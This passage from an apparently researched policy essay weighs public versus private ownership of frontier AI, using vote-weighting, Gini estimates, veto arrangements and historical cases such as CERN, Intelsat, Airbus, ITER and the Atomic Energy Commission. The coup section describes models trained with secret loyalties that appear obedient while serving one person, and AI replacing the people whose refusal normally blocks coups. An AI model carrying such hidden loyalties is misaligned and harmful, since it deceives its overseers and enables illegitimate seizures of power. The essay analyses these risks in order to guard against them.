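*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) raises a more practical objection. It calls democratic control of large language models illusory because building them takes immense effort, and it compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can run. But voters can control a technology they can't run themselves. After Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, Italy closed its plants.

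Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments about democratising AI that they consider plausible at first but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may still have drawbacks. They also say that much of the dispute arises because people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means.

### Four things people want to democratise

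Seger and colleagues found that AI companies use "democratisation" to mean four different things. Each has its own methods, and none strictly requires public ownership.

| What would be democratised | What it means | Example | How to get it without public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | More people can use AI | Stability AI's free image generator | Cheap services and better internet access |
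| Development | More people can build and alter AI | BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 volunteers built with French government money | Open-weight models and grants of compute |
| Profits | More people share the money | The Windfall Clause, a binding promise to give away part of any enormous profits | Taxes and voluntary agreements |
| Governance | More people influence decisions | Laws, public hearings and citizens' assemblies | Regulation |

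These aims can conflict. A tool that designs drugs would directly help fairly few researchers, but someone could also use it to find new poisons. Voters might sensibly restrict the tool and share the medicines, which would be democratic governance but would make use of the tool less democratic. Seger and colleagues think governance should take priority, because wider use, development and profit-sharing are good only if the people affected want them.

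Open release is the hardest case. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended it by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. But he was also unelected, and his company's decision to publish its model was almost impossible to reverse. When Meta tried to limit its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, someone leaked it within about a week. A company that publishes its model gives up control without giving voters any, because they can no longer decide to restrict it.

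Much of the argument over public AI mixes up these meanings. When Baig and Annett called for the public to share in AI's profits, Khanna replied in part that state laboratories would develop it badly, but both positions could be right. Himmelreich's objection to mass participation in governance doesn't apply to cheap access or a public dividend. Cheap access also doesn't settle who should govern AI. New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* argues that "democracy is about much more than access" and depends on a fair and equal way of making collective decisions.

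Seger and colleagues treat a decision as legitimate when people accept that the process was fair and well considered. Acceptance is easier to measure than fairness but also easier to fake, since a government with very persuasive AI might get people to accept almost anything. A public project would therefore also need some test of fairness that doesn't depend on public acceptance.

### Who the voters would be

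Even people who agree on democratic governance may disagree about who should vote. Employees have a claim because they know the most about a laboratory's work and have to obey its managers. They may also own stock that gains value when the company moves fast. Citizens have a claim because they pay for a public project and live under their country's laws. But people everywhere live with the effects of AI, and Himmelreich points out that this makes it very hard to say who should take part.

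One Project proposes a Global AI Assembly, in which people chosen by lottery would set goals and limits and a body of experts would turn them into standards. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but in a global assembly of 1,000 people the chance would be about one in eight million. Nearly everyone would have to trust that the assembly included people like them. The assembly would still have a better claim to speak for the public than an open consultation, where participants select themselves.

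One Project also wants public shareholdings to be independent of any administration, so that whoever won the last election doesn't control AI. This is reasonable, since a president could otherwise use the shares to reward friends. But elections are how most people remove leaders they dislike. If an assembly controlled the shares and made a terrible decision, voters would need some way to overrule it, and a determined president could try to use it too.

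In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill argues for a coalition of democratic countries rather than a global democracy, mainly because the United States would never give up so much power and might build AGI alone if others insisted. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

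The note also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding dictatorship. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This may be right about diversity, but it is a strange way to measure fairness, because adding nine people to a dictatorship of one then counts as much as adding 7.2 billion people to a coalition of 800 million.

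Within the coalition, each country's vote would have a fixed weight. If every country in the world had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much power per person as the US. If votes depended on current population, a country might create huge numbers of digital citizens after AGI to win more votes. Fixed weights prevent this, but Forethought admits that they could become very unfair as populations change.

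### How unequal each kind of ownership would be

Bostrom's claim that global shareholding would be more equal than an American public project rests on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so even if they all had equal stakes in a national project, the global coefficient would be about 0.96.

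The Gini coefficient for wealth in general is about 0.89. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for shares, because they are more concentrated among the rich than wealth overall. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of listed shares but only about 35 per cent of all wealth.

The 0.96 is easy to derive. Line up everyone in the world from the smallest owner to the largest, and plot how much of the project the people so far own between them. If a fraction p of humanity owns everything in equal parts, the line stays at zero until it reaches the first owner and then climbs straight to 1. The area under it is a triangle of base p and height 1, so B = p/2. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, so:

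G = 1 − p

Bostrom gives only the American and shareholder figures in this table. The others apply the same formula to different groups.

| Who owns the project | Share of humanity | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, equally | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| The nine founders of MacAskill's treaty, equally per person | About 9% | 0.91 |
| The nine founders and India, equally per person | About 27% | 0.73 |
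| Everyone, equally | 100% | 0 |
| Shareholders worldwide | Varies with wealth | 0.90–0.92 |

An equally owned public project therefore spreads ownership more equally than shareholding does only if it includes more than about 8 to 10 per cent of humanity. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have about that share of the world's population.

His treaty wouldn't split the equity equally, however. If the founders owned all of it in his suggested proportions, 52 parts for the US and 15 for the other eight, the coefficient would rise to about 0.94. But he also reserves 10 parts for all countries in good standing. If every country qualified, and the reserved parts were worth the same to each person, the coefficient would fall to about 0.82, even before any other country bought shares. On this measure, the treaty would be more equal than shareholding, unlike a purely American project.

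The Gini coefficient is a poor measure of power, because control isn't divided in proportion to money. At that stage of the treaty, the US would have over two-thirds of the votes and could decide everything, even though the coefficient would be lower. Companies can separate votes from money even further, as Anthropic has done with its founders' special share.

Fund managers also vote on behalf of many investors. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this to voters delegating power to politicians. The comparison is only partly right, because investors can move their money but can't vote a fund manager out, and the richest investors have the most money to move.

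His estimate also covers share ownership in general, and ownership of the leading AI companies could be much more concentrated. However, he assumes that all Americans would have equal influence over a national project, which favors the project. He adds that taxes on AI companies in many countries would spread the benefits of private ownership further. A public project could also give money to foreigners, but only if its own voters agreed.

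### How one project could make a coup easier

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working, and enough of the public has to stay at home. Any of them can refuse, which helps protect against coups. AI that could do the work of soldiers, police, intelligence analysts and propagandists would remove much of that protection, and a small group might then seize power with hardly any human help.

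In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar argue that a merger would make this more likely in three ways. It would remove rivals that had the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI, because a project without competitors has no need to sell its best systems. It would also tie the developer closely to the US government. A president has time to work closely with one project but not with ten, so if there were ten, some would probably stay more independent.

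They worry in particular about secret loyalties. Someone inside the project might train a model to appear obedient to the government while serving one person. If the army or the civil service adopted the model, that person would secretly control it. Where several laboratories compete, one might notice odd behaviour in a rival's model and would be glad to report it. In a single project, the only people able to find the problem might work for the person who caused it.

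Secrecy would make this worse. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, the vice-president, didn't learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt died. Electing both men gave voters no control over a project they didn't know about.

Davidson and Hadshar accept that careful rules could reduce the danger. The law could require the project to share its models with other companies and to publish what its models can do and how dangerous they are. It could also ban the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. But these protections would depend on policy, and a monopoly would suffer for breaking the rules only if somebody enforced them, whereas an ordinary company loses customers when it stops selling good products. Davidson and Hadshar say they haven't seen a plan that would clearly survive once the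 project became very powerful.

This danger is their main reason for preferring several projects, but they are very uncertain. Much depends on what would happen without a merger. If one company is going to leave the others far behind anyway, a merger would add less to the concentration of power than it seems to.

### Private power and the case for a coalition

A private company could also become too powerful, and the world-government note describes how this might happen to any developer. Whoever runs the first AGI project decides whose instructions the AGI follows. If the AGI then improves itself rapidly, the project could soon automate most of the economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could make the project give any of that power back, though it might choose to.

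Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on progress being very fast, lasting a long time and happening mostly inside one project. If competitors catch up within months, or factories take years to build, existing governments will have time to respond.

If it did happen, a company would be a poor place for that much power. Company law exists to protect investors and creditors, and nobody has tested it as a way to govern a population. A chief executive might train the AGI to obey him personally, or ignore the board once he no longer needed it. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to the largest shareholders. Elected governments have at least had a long time to develop ways of removing leaders. If several governments were in charge, they could also resist one that became authoritarian.

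In the note, MacAskill expects a government to take over any company that gets close to this kind of power. If that is right, keeping AGI private isn't really an option, and the choice is between a coalition with time to agree on rules and one government acting in a hurry. This is probably the most persuasive part of his case, though a government might act too late or prefer the gradual controls of soft nationalisation.

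The note also says that a private company is the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, which complicates its argument. The company's own government starts out much stronger and can monitor and seize it. A coalition of governments would have fewer rivals able to stop it. So a coalition may be safer once it has overwhelming power, but it is also more likely to gain that power.

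Some made-up numbers show how this could go either way. Suppose a private company has a 5 per cent chance of gaining overwhelming power and would become a dictatorship in four out of five such cases. The risk of dictatorship is then 4 per cent. If a coalition has a 20 per cent chance of gaining the same power and would become a dictatorship in one case out of ten, the risk is 2 per cent, and the coalition is safer. If the coalition would become a dictatorship in three cases out of ten, the risk is 6 per cent, and the company is safer.

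To lower the risk, the note proposes an interim arrangement that expires after a set number of years, when people can use AGI to help design something better. It also proposes giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible promises to respect their independence, since otherwise they might steal the model or attack the project's data centres. An expiry date is useful only if members can't cancel it, and the US might be able to do so alone in the early years of MacAskill's treaty. The note explicitly covers only this scenario and doesn't claim that a coalition is best overall.

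### Two vetoes

Bostrom would rather keep AGI in a private company under government supervision. In an appendix to his paper, he says this could create a "dual veto", because both the company and the government would have significant power. Only one of them would have a veto if the government ran the project itself or left the company unregulated.

If the government and the company would each agree to some abuse of power with a probability of 20 per cent, and they decide independently, the chance that both agree is 4 per cent. But they may not decide independently, because the government could be the company's biggest customer and officials may hope to work there later. If the company goes along with half of the abuses that the government wants, the chance that both agree rises to 10 per cent.

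Having several companies weakens the company veto further, because a government that one company refuses can ask another. If five capable companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 67 per cent. However, competition between companies also makes wrongdoing easier to expose, as Davidson and Hadshar argue.

According to One Project, the US Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safety guardrails, and accepted nearly identical terms from a competitor. The case shows that a private company can refuse a government's demands, which a state laboratory would find much harder, but also that the government can punish the company and buy from another supplier.

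A veto also works only on decisions that both sides know about. The government can't block a secret loyalty that it hasn't discovered, and a company can't block the misuse of a model that now runs on military computers. Vetoes can block action but can't compel it, so neither side could use its veto to make the other share the benefits of AI with poor countries.

Public ownership can give more than one party a veto. In a coalition, each member that can stop the project has one, so the shutdown switches in MacAskill's proposal may matter more than the voting shares. Within one country, a court, a legislature and an independent inspector could each have the power to halt a public laboratory. These vetoes are more effective if their holders have their own technical experts and don't owe their jobs to the same leader.

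They would also have to be ready before a crisis. Bostrom compares very rapid AI progress to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their own judgement because there is no time to write regulations. The faster AI advances, the more depends on the character and competence of a few people, whether in a company or a state. A legislature could decide beforehand who those people are, who is allowed to watch them work, and who can switch the machines off.

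## Historical comparisons: CERN, Intelsat, ITER, Airbus and the Atomic Energy Commission

Governments have built difficult technology together before, and some have run a technology as a state monopoly. Supporters of public AI point to the CERN physics laboratory, the Intelsat satellite system and the aircraft maker Airbus. Opponents can point to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that is running more than a decade late, and to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear technology after the Second World War. However, one of the projects that supporters cite nearly collapsed, and the Atomic Energy Commission did its main job very quickly.

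### CERN

After the war, European countries could not individually afford particle accelerators as large as those American laboratories were building, so twelve governments agreed to pay for one together at CERN. A French official read out the proposal at a conference in December 1949, and the treaty came into force in 1954. In a newsletter essay that he admits is partly inference, Seifert argues that the United States had strategic reasons to help, because a shared laboratory would bring West Germany back into European science and, without nuclear reactors, would not help anyone build a bomb.

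Each CERN member country has one vote, and the council decides most things by simple majority, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and Bulgaria pays less than a hundredth, but their votes count equally. Large countries can accept that more easily when the product is knowledge that will be published anyway.

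CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, and its second, which started in 1959, was briefly the most powerful in the world, but the discoveries took longer. Brookhaven, an American laboratory with a very similar machine, made several of the most important discoveries of the 1960s, partly because CERN had put more thought into its accelerator than into its experiments. CERN caught up in the 1970s. It later found the Higgs boson, and one of its staff invented the World Wide Web.

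CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, had fairly ordinary cost overruns and delays. In 2001 managers added about 480 million Swiss francs to its planned cost of 2.6 billion, and the start slipped from 2005 to 2008. No single legislature could have cancelled it, whereas Congress cancelled an even bigger American collider, already begun in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion.

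CERN had no commercial rivals, but it did compete with American public laboratories, and physicists everywhere could see who was ahead.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the US government chose to work with partners. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and a service for poor countries would spread American influence. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own satellites, which would mostly have linked rich countries. Forethought thinks AT&T's plan was probably the fastest way to create an international service, though not a global one.

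Intelsat's founding members signed an interim agreement in August 1964. They put in capital and paid for what they used, and in return they got the service, a share of the profits and free access to the inventions. COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had set up for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites.

Intelsat allocated votes according to telephone traffic. The US share, which counted long domestic calls such as those to Hawaii, began at 60.1 per cent. Important decisions needed 12.5 points on top of the US share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the US also needed votes from at least part of Europe. If members still disagreed about a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, which the US could meet with the votes of those three countries alone. In practice, members decided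 most things unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after the agreement and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That was unusually fast for an international body, but Intelsat had a head start because COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed and the US government already had the rockets. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leading country can share a technology quickly, but weaker evidence that a group of countries can invent one quickly.

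The US later gave up some control in return for this speed. It had promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT.

The US also tried to protect Intelsat's monopoly. When France and West Germany wanted an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellite, the US agreed only if they didn't operate the satellite commercially. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. An exclusive AI project that relied on control of chips could similarly lead the countries it excluded to develop their own.

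Competition arrived anyway, from national satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables after that. Intelsat's rules required it to charge every country the same price, so when rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it had no rivals and could have charged much more. Rich members lost interest and privatised it in 2001. Its monopoly had lasted over a decade and given poor countries a service that AT&T probably wouldn't have offered. Forethought counts that as success, which seems fair, although Forethought is also proposing Intelsat as a model.

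### Airbus

By the late 1960s American companies, led by Boeing, made most of the world's large passenger jets. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop one together. Britain pulled out in 1969 because it doubted that the plane would sell, though a British company still made the wings. In 1970 a French and a German company set up Airbus as equal partners. A Spanish company took a stake of about 4 per cent the next year, and Britain came back in 1979 with 20 per cent.

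Airbus's first plane, the A300, entered service in 1974, seven years after the governments' agreement. It was a good plane, but few airlines bought it, and Airbus went for more than a year in 1976 and 1977 with hardly any new orders. It then lent four planes to an American airline, Eastern, for six months, and Eastern liked them enough to order 23.

A private company might well have given up before that. Lockheed, which made a competing plane, left the passenger aircraft business in 1981, even though the US government had guaranteed its loans ten years earlier. Here the kind of soft budget that Kornai warned about sustained a good product until customers accepted it, though it could just as easily have sustained a bad one.

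Airbus first delivered more planes than Boeing in 2003. By then it had been in business for 33 years.

The governments funded Airbus mainly through launch aid, which was a loan for part of the cost of developing a new model. Airbus repaid the loan with a fee on each plane it sold, so the governments lost money if the plane sold badly. The US government says that Airbus received $18 billion in subsidised financing, most of it launch aid. That is the amount lent, and the subsidy is only the interest Airbus saved by not borrowing from a commercial lender. Suppose a government lends €1 billion for ten years at 3 per cent interest, when a bank would have charged 8 per cent. Airbus repays €1.34 billion instead of €2.16 billion, a saving worth about €380 million at the time of the loan.

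The loans also led to tariffs. After a dispute that began in 2004, the World Trade Organization allowed the US to put tariffs on $7.5 billion a year of European goods because the loans had harmed Boeing. A year later it let the EU do the same to $4 billion of American goods because Boeing had received subsidies too. Airlines everywhere gained from having a second strong supplier, but the European taxpayers who took the risk received only part of that gain.

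Airbus succeeded partly because it was willing to buy parts from outside Europe. It put American engines on the A300 because airlines trusted them. But the partner companies were both its owners and its suppliers, so each had a reason to hide what its parts cost. They merged most of their operations into a single company in 2001. Even after that, the German and French factories used different versions of the same design software for the A380, and the wiring didn't fit. The plane was about two years late, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after delivering only 251.

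### ITER

ITER began as a gesture of peace between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Its purpose is to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, could work as a source of energy. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it will not generate electricity. Europe pays almost half the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US each pay about 9 per cent.

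ITER's members contribute mostly parts rather than money, because each wants its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor. The main vertical magnets come from Europe and Japan, the central one from the US, and others from China, Russia and Europe. A Chinese-led group will assemble the divertor, which removes heat and waste from the reactor, from parts supplied by Japan, Europe and Russia.

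The steel chamber that will hold ITER's fuel has nine sections. Europe was originally supposed to make seven and South Korea two, but Europe transferred two of its sections to South Korea in 2016. According to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), the last section arrived on site in October 2026, sixteen years after work on Europe's sections began.

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the US left the project in 1998 because the design would cost €10 billion. The remaining members halved the cost by redesigning the machine, and the US came back in 2003. The members then argued for 18 months about where to build it. They signed the treaty in 2006, and by 2010 the estimated cost had risen to about €15 billion.

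The most important date is when the reactor will first run on deuterium and tritium, the fuel that a power station would use. It has moved like this:

| Date of schedule | Start of deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2026 |
| 2010 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2039 |

Under ITER's current schedule, research begins in 2034 and the machine reaches full magnetic energy in 2036, according to World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. The machine is scheduled to produce ten times its heating power in 2044. The members' council said in June 2026 that the project was still following this plan, according to ITER (2026).

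The 2024 change delayed full magnetic energy by three years and deuterium-tritium operation by four, according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024). Newspapers reported a delay of almost ten years, because the 2016 schedule had promised a "first plasma" in 2025. That is a little unfair, since the summary describes this first plasma as a brief test of an incomplete machine, with little scientific value. But the 2016 schedule was already very late, and ITER's managers had known since 2020 that they would miss it.

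ITER has no official total cost. Pietro Barabaschi, its director-general, said in 2024 that the delay would add €5 billion, but he wouldn't give an overall figure because members contribute so much in components instead of money. Adding the €5 billion to the 2010 estimate gives a rough total of €20 billion. According to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, the EU's auditors expect the new plan to add €4.2 billion to contributions to the EU's own ITER agency, and they doubt that the EU's nuclear budget can keep funding them. The project is now due to end in 2059 instead of 2042.

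ITER blames its delays on the pandemic, the novelty of the parts, poor quality control and optimistic planning. Dividing the work among the members probably also made the quality problems harder to fix, though ITER doesn't list it as a cause. Some sections of the chamber had edges that were the wrong shape for welding, and the cooling pipes on the heat shields cracked. Workers had to rebuild the edges and replace the pipes before restarting assembly in 2024.

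Six ITER members made the superconducting wire for the magnets, using nine suppliers, and this went fairly well. World production of the type that is harder to make rose from 15 tonnes a year to 100.

Better management also seems to have helped, even though members still contribute by supplying parts. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, reports that workers took 18 months to assemble and install one section of the reactor in 2021 and six and a half months for a recent one. He also says the project is on schedule and each €110 of budgeted work now costs €100. He measures both against a plan his own team had only just written, so it is too early to say ITER has recovered.

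### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to put nuclear technology under civilian control. The president appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's approval, and a committee of Congress supervised it. The commission owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and the plants that produced it. It hired companies and universities to run most of its sites.

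The Atomic Energy Commission quickly delivered what the government most wanted. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and by 1955 it and the navy had a nuclear submarine at sea. Electricity took longer. One of its experimental reactors lit a few light bulbs in 1951, but the first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, didn't open until the end of 1957. Congress had loosened the government's monopoly in 1954 by letting private companies own reactors under licence, though the government kept owning the fuel for another ten years.

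James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, cites the Atomic Energy Commission as a warning in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He argues that it put weapons ahead of electricity, which might otherwise have become almost free, and that its environmental record turned the public against nuclear power.

Weapons did come first, but private companies would not necessarily have produced electricity sooner. The Soviet Union opened a small nuclear power station in 1954 and Britain a large one in 1956, and both were state projects. American electricity companies hesitated even when they were free to build. In 1957 Congress had to limit how much they would owe after an accident, and the first large plant built with private money started in 1960. No one has made nuclear power almost free, since most of the cost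 is in building the plant. France came closer than most to a cheap and complete system, through a state-owned electricity company that built more than 50 reactors.

Erwin's complaint about safety is much stronger. The commission tested bombs in Nevada and assured people living downwind that the fallout was harmless. Congress apologised to them in 1990 and paid compensation to many who had developed cancer. The commission also had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and it often neglected regulation. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. Erwin credits this regulator with allowing most of today's American plants to be built, but electricity companies had ordered nearly all of them while the commission still existed.

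The Atomic Energy Commission is good evidence that a public developer shouldn't regulate itself, especially if it can keep its mistakes secret, but weak evidence that public ownership slows technological development.

The Hill article gives a better example of slow government, from 1903. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, spent the modern equivalent of $1.6 million in federal money on a flying machine that crashed twice into the Potomac River. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew a plane that had cost them $2,000. Langley's failure did little harm because the Wrights were free to try something else, whereas under an exclusive project they would have needed his permission.

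### Sharing out the work

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want some of the money back as contracts for their own companies. The fair-return rule formalises this by giving each member contracts in proportion to its payments. The European Space Agency, the best-known user of the rule, divides a country's share of the contracts by its share of the payments. If a country pays 20 per cent and gets 15 per cent of the work, its score is 0.75, and the agency has to find it more work.

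The direct cost of reserving work for companies from the funding countries can be fairly small. If a fifth of the work goes to companies that charge 30 per cent more than the best bidder, the whole project costs 6 per cent more. The larger danger is that managers can't drop a supplier that does bad work, because its government is paying for the project.

The four international bodies divided work among their members in different ways. Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies matched the best price and quality. CERN lets companies from countries with few contracts match the lowest bid if their own was close to it. The Airbus partners divided the work roughly by ownership, but airlines could refuse to buy the aircraft. ITER set much of the division of work in its founding agreement, and it has had the most trouble. Four cases can't establish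 a rule, but a European rocket programme provides a closer comparison.

In the 1960s several European countries built a rocket called Europa. Britain made the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, but nobody was really in charge of the whole project. Europa never put a satellite into orbit. Many of the same countries then built Ariane under the fair-return rule, but this time France paid more than half the cost and its space agency ran the project. By the end of the 1980s Ariane was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites. A project can apparently succeed under fair return if one competent organisation can overrule the others. Tan and colleagues want their Airbus for AI to have no permanent quotas, but having a clear leader may matter more than avoiding them.

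### Rivals, goals and exits

| | CERN | Intelsat | Airbus | ITER | Atomic Energy Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1954 | 1964 | 1970 | 2006 | 1946 |
| First working product | 1957 | 1965 | 1974 | 2034, if on schedule | 1957, for a full-scale power station |
| Main rivals | American public laboratories | Few until the 1970s | Boeing and other American companies | None at first; now private fusion companies | The Soviet Union, in weapons |
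| Goal | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear, but with unproven technology | Clear for weapons, less so for electricity |
| Who could leave | Members | Members and, later, customers | Members and customers | Members only after ten years; Europe never | Private companies had no alternative until 1954 |

The public bodies in the table tended to work fastest when they had a rival, which didn't have to be a company. CERN competed with Brookhaven, while Intelsat's founders and the American weapons programme competed with the Soviet Union. ITER had no rival for most of its life. But rivalry also led to the Atomic Energy Commission's worst behaviour, as it rushed its bomb tests because the Soviet Union was doing the same. A public AI laboratory in a race with China might be both quick and careless for the same reason.

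A clear goal helps, but it isn't enough. ITER has a very precise goal but is difficult because nobody has built anything like it, whereas Airbus knew from the start that large passenger jets could fly. A public body that copied last year's best AI model would be in Airbus's position, while one that tried to reach AGI first would be more like ITER.

Customers' freedom to go elsewhere can be useful. Airlines that wouldn't buy the A300 forced Airbus to improve its terms. The effect is less predictable when members leave. The American departure from ITER in 1998 led to a cheaper design but also delayed the project by years.

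The ITER treaty makes it hard for members to leave. None could withdraw for the first ten years, and one that withdraws must still pay its share of construction. These rules have held the project together through serious quarrels. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions. Expelling it would be awkward because the reactor needs Russian parts. An AI consortium with the same rules would be stable, but its members would have little power to stop it from wasting their money.

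### Five famous cases

People choose these examples because they are famous, and usually because they already support a conclusion. An opponent could replace the three successes with the Europa rocket, the cancelled Texas collider and Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed at great expense and sold only to their own national airlines. A supporter could replace ITER with the Human Genome Project.

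Five cases are too few to show which features matter, even if they were chosen fairly. The table compares rivals, goals and exits, and the division of work is a fourth feature. If each could only be good or bad, there would be 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. Airbus had rivals, a clear goal, customers who could leave and patient governments, so we can't tell from its history which of these it needed. No one knows what would have happened without these institutions, either. AT&T might have built a better satellite network than Forethought expects, and without Airbus another American company might have challenged Boeing.

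### How frontier AI differs

Airbus could take 33 years to catch up because passenger jets stay useful for decades, whereas AI models stay useful for months. CERN took more than four years to get from a conference speech to a treaty in force. A similar delay today would leave a public AI laboratory several model generations behind before it had hired anyone.

ITER's parts are one-off designs, while an AI data centre contains thousands of identical chips that a government can order from a supplier. Chatham House points out that a public AI laboratory could therefore expand much faster than past physics projects did. If chips are scarce, though, the laboratory would have to outbid companies for them.

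Money would also make cooperation harder. CERN's large members tolerate one vote each because they aren't giving up any profits. Intelsat's members had more at stake and weighted their votes. AGI could be worth far more than either, so countries would probably fight harder over votes and contracts. Forethought is more hopeful because even a small share of that value might persuade a country to join.

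Governments also start from a weaker position than they did in the 1960s. They had paid for much of the early satellite research and owned the rockets, whereas private companies now own most of the AI chips and employ most of the experts. But the US now depends on its allies for chips, which would give them a stronger bargaining position than Europe had in 1964.

Secrecy may be the most important difference between a public AI project and CERN or Intelsat. CERN publishes its results, and Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions. A public body with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon couldn't safely do either. It would have to work more like the Atomic Energy Commission, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred from sharing weapons secrets even with Britain, a wartime partner in building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with the help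 of designs that spies had stolen during the war, and ended the American monopoly after four years. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. A public AI project might start with a lead of only a few months.

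## Statistical studies of ownership and innovation

Economists have studied how public ownership usually affects an organisation, which five famous projects can't show, by comparing large numbers of state-owned and private firms and by following firms that governments sold. In most early studies, private firms did better. Later findings are more mixed, especially on innovation.

### State-owned and private firms

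The best-known comparison of private and state-owned firms is *Ownership and Performance in Competitive Environments* (Boardman and Vining, 1989). Earlier researchers had mostly studied monopolies and regulated industries, where it is hard to tell whether a firm does badly because the state owns it or because it has no rivals. Boardman and Vining instead compared private, state-owned and mixed firms among the 500 largest industrial firms outside the US in 1983. The state-owned and mixed firms were significantly less profitable and less productive than the private ones. Megginson and Netter (2001), who reviewed this study and dozens of others in *From State to Market*, report that mixed firms were no more profitable than fully state-owned ones.

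The main weakness of Boardman and Vining's study is that it used a single year, soon after a deep recession, when governments had political reasons to keep loss-making steelworks open. But two other economists repeated the comparison for 1975, 1985 and 1995, and again found private firms more profitable, often by a wide margin.

Isaac Ehrlich and colleagues studied 23 international airlines between 1973 and 1983. They estimated that a change from full state ownership to full private ownership would raise an airline's long-run productivity growth by 1.6 to 2 percentage points a year. After ten years, the airline would be 17 to 22 per cent more productive than if it had stayed state-owned. Selling only part of it would make little difference. The airlines did similar work, which makes the comparison fairer than most. However, the estimate assumes that they were all trying to keep costs down,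 and a government may want its airline to serve some towns at a loss.

State ownership doesn't always have this effect. During the Second World War the US government seized German and Japanese shares in American companies. It held between 35 and 100 per cent of the stock in 17 of them, for up to 23 years. Stacey Kole and Harold Mulherin found no significant difference between these companies and private ones. The government behaved like a passive investor, and the companies had competitors. But Kole and Mulherin could find good comparisons for only five of the 17, so they might have missed even a fairly large difference.

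Jonathan Karpoff compared 35 government-funded and 57 privately funded expeditions to the Arctic between 1818 and 1909. His study may be the most relevant in Megginson and Netter's review to exploring an unknown technology. The private expeditions made most of the major discoveries, while the government ones had most of the lost ships and deaths. This was still true after he allowed for each expedition's aims, nationality, decade and leader's experience. Greater risk-taking alone would not explain the government expeditions' losses, because it should also have led to more discoveries.

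Karpoff's result is evidence against assuming that a public AI laboratory would be careful. But private explorers had a strong reason to avoid disasters because their own lives were at risk, whereas an AI company can put strangers at risk.

### What happened when governments sold firms

Researchers can also compare the same firm before and after privatisation. A World Bank study of twelve large firms in Britain, Chile, Malaysia and Mexico estimated what would have happened if the state had kept them. It found that society gained from privatisation in eleven cases, and that the average gain was worth 26 per cent of the firm's sales before privatisation. The study's main weakness is its reliance on a guess about how the firms would have done under continued state ownership.

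In Mexico, Rafael La Porta and Florencio López-de-Silanes studied 218 privatised firms. Output rose by 54 per cent, jobs fell by half, and operating profitability rose by 24 percentage points. They attributed about 5 per cent of the rise in profitability to higher prices, 31 per cent to money that had gone to the dismissed workers, and 64 per cent to higher productivity.

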